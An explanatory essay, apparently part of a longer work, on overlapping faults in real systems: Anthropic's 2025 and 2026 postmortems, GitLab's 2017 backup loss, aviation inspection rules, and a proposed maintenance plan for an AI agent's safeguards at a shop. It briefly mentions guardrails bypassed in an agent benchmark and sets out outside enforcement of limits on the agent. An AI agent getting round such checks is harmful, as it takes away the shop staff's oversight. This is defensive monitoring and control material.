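Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen and DeepSeek models, and stronger ones may do better. They also acknowledge that real systems can have several kinds of fault at once, which their benchmark does not cover. Until someone tests AI models on diagnosing such combinations, engineers have little reason to trust them to tell the faults apart.

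### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Overlapping faults can also confuse the people who run a system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Began | What it did | Models affected | Remedy began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
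| Corrupted output | 25 August | Produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September |

The routing error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get a series of poor answers while another noticed nothing.

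The reports seemed to conflict because each bug had different symptoms and affected different services at different rates. Together, the bugs looked like random variation. Fixing one would not have cleared up the confusion. When engineers reversed the cause of the corrupted output on 2 September, Sonnet 4 users could still encounter the routing error. Anyone who judged the fix only by whether complaints stopped might have concluded that it had failed.

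In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which unintentionally hid the compiler bug as well. In August, believing they had fixed the cause of that problem, they removed the workaround and exposed the compiler bug. Even then, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Before removing a workaround, a team should therefore turn it off in testing and repeat any tests that the workaround might have been helping the system pass.

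Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

Noise can hide a small fault. Suppose a model normally answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance typically moves the score by about 13 questions in either direction. A bug that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would affect about eight questions, so the score would look normal even if the model got all eight wrong.

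Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Such a specific test can catch faults that an average score misses, because even one Thai word in an answer to an English question is suspicious.

A similar problem occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product, two of which overlapped for about two weeks. One change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity, but instead cleared it at every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public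 version, which would remove one difference between the system it tests and the one the public uses.

### How GitLab's backups failed together

Safeguards that pass their tests can still stop working later. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair the standby copy of the company's main database and started deleting the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the staff's search for another copy.

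| Possible source | Why it could not restore recent data |
|---|---|
| Standby database | Engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair |
| Daily backup in online storage | The storage was empty, because the backup program was the wrong version and stopped with an error |
| Disk snapshots | Staff had not switched them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | It was almost 24 hours old |

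GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had made by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The company lost about six hours of data, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the snapshot, it would have lost nearly a day of data. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks.

The backup program sent emails when it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Both the backup failure and the alarm failure stayed hidden until staff needed the data. Staff had left the disk snapshots off because they assumed the other methods were sufficient. Nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them.

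GitLab planned hourly snapshots, backup monitoring, automatic restore tests and a named owner for data safety. It preferred these measures to blocking dangerous commands, which protects against one kind of mistake, because working backups also help after a disk fails.

### Inspections and broken equipment in aviation

Aviation has formal rules for the two problems that GitLab faced: finding hidden failures, and deciding whether to keep operating after finding one.

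If an aircraft's safety depends on finding a latent failure in time, the maker must set a mandatory inspection, which the FAA calls a certification maintenance requirement. The inspection and its interval become part of the aircraft's limitations, so an airline cannot skip it even if the equipment seems fine. If a valve fails without any sign about once in a million flight hours, inspecting it every 1,000 hours limits the chance that it is broken to about 1 in 1,000 at most.

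An airliner may take off with certain equipment broken, under conditions set out in its minimum equipment list. The FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline prepares its own, which may be stricter but not more lenient. Each entry gives the number of that item that must work, and may require a maintenance task, a change in how the crew fly, or both. It also sets a deadline for repair, commonly three, ten or 120 days. An item that is not on the list must work if the aircraft needs it to be airworthy.

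A defect that the list permits may be safe alone but unsafe in combination with another. Both could add to the pilots' work, or one could remove the backup that made the other acceptable. The airline and crew therefore have to consider how the defects affect one another.

### Upkeep for an agent's safeguards

A restore drill is like a mandatory inspection for backups. Once a month, staff at the shop could restore the latest backup to a separate machine, count the orders, open a few of them and time the process. The drill should assume the original is lost, because that loss is what defeated PocketOS's backups. If a shop can survive only four hours without its orders, an 18-hour restore is too slow, even if no data is missing.

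The backup system should also send a message after every successful backup, and a monitor should alert a named person if none arrives. This is safer than GitLab's setup, which emailed staff about failures. When those emails were rejected, staff received nothing, just as they would have after a successful backup. Once a month, someone can hold back the success message to check whether the alert gets through.

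Planted errors can show whether other monitors still work. On an ordinary day, a duplicate check that approves everything leaves the same record as one that works, which is why the bypassed guardrails in AgentChaosBench were so hard to find. The shop's software could submit a dummy duplicate refund every hour and alert staff if the check approves it. At 600 refunds in an eight-hour day, at most about 75 refunds would then go through unchecked before staff knew. The shop's check was off for three weeks, during which about 12,600 refunds would have gone through at that rate if the shop opened every day. The dummy must follow the same path through the software as a real request but use an account that holds no money.

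**Expiry dates on credentials** limit how long a forgotten password or token stays dangerous. Suppose staff leave one token a month in a file that an agent can read. After two years, 24 of them will be usable if they never expire, but only about one if each lasts 30 days. Expiry can also break safeguards, for example when a backup program's own token expires. An expired token combined with a failed alarm belongs in the test plan, since it would repeat GitLab's accident with a different cause.

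Finally, the shop needs its own minimum equipment list, which defines when the agent must work with fewer powers and when it must stop. The time limits here are only examples.

| What is out of order | What the agent may still do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for old records | Pay refunds after rereading the payment provider's records | 3 days |
| Duplicate check | Look up orders and prepare refunds, which wait in a queue | 1 day |
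| Backup that failed its restore drill | Anything except deleting or overwriting customer data | 1 day |
| Record of the agent's actions | Nothing | Stop at once |
| Two or more of these | Look up orders, if the record of its actions still works | 1 day |

If the time limit passes without a repair, the agent stops, because a temporary arrangement could otherwise become permanent. Software outside the model has to enforce the list, because the model may not detect that a safeguard is down, and an instruction in its context can be cut off or overridden.

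The shop should also test stopping the agent. Staff could halt it just after it has sent a refund request, then confirm that the restarted software checks whether the payment went through before doing anything else.

All these tests carry some risk. A restore drill aimed at the wrong machine could overwrite live data, much as GitLab's engineer deleted the main database while repairing the standby. The program that runs the drill should therefore not have permission to write to the live database.
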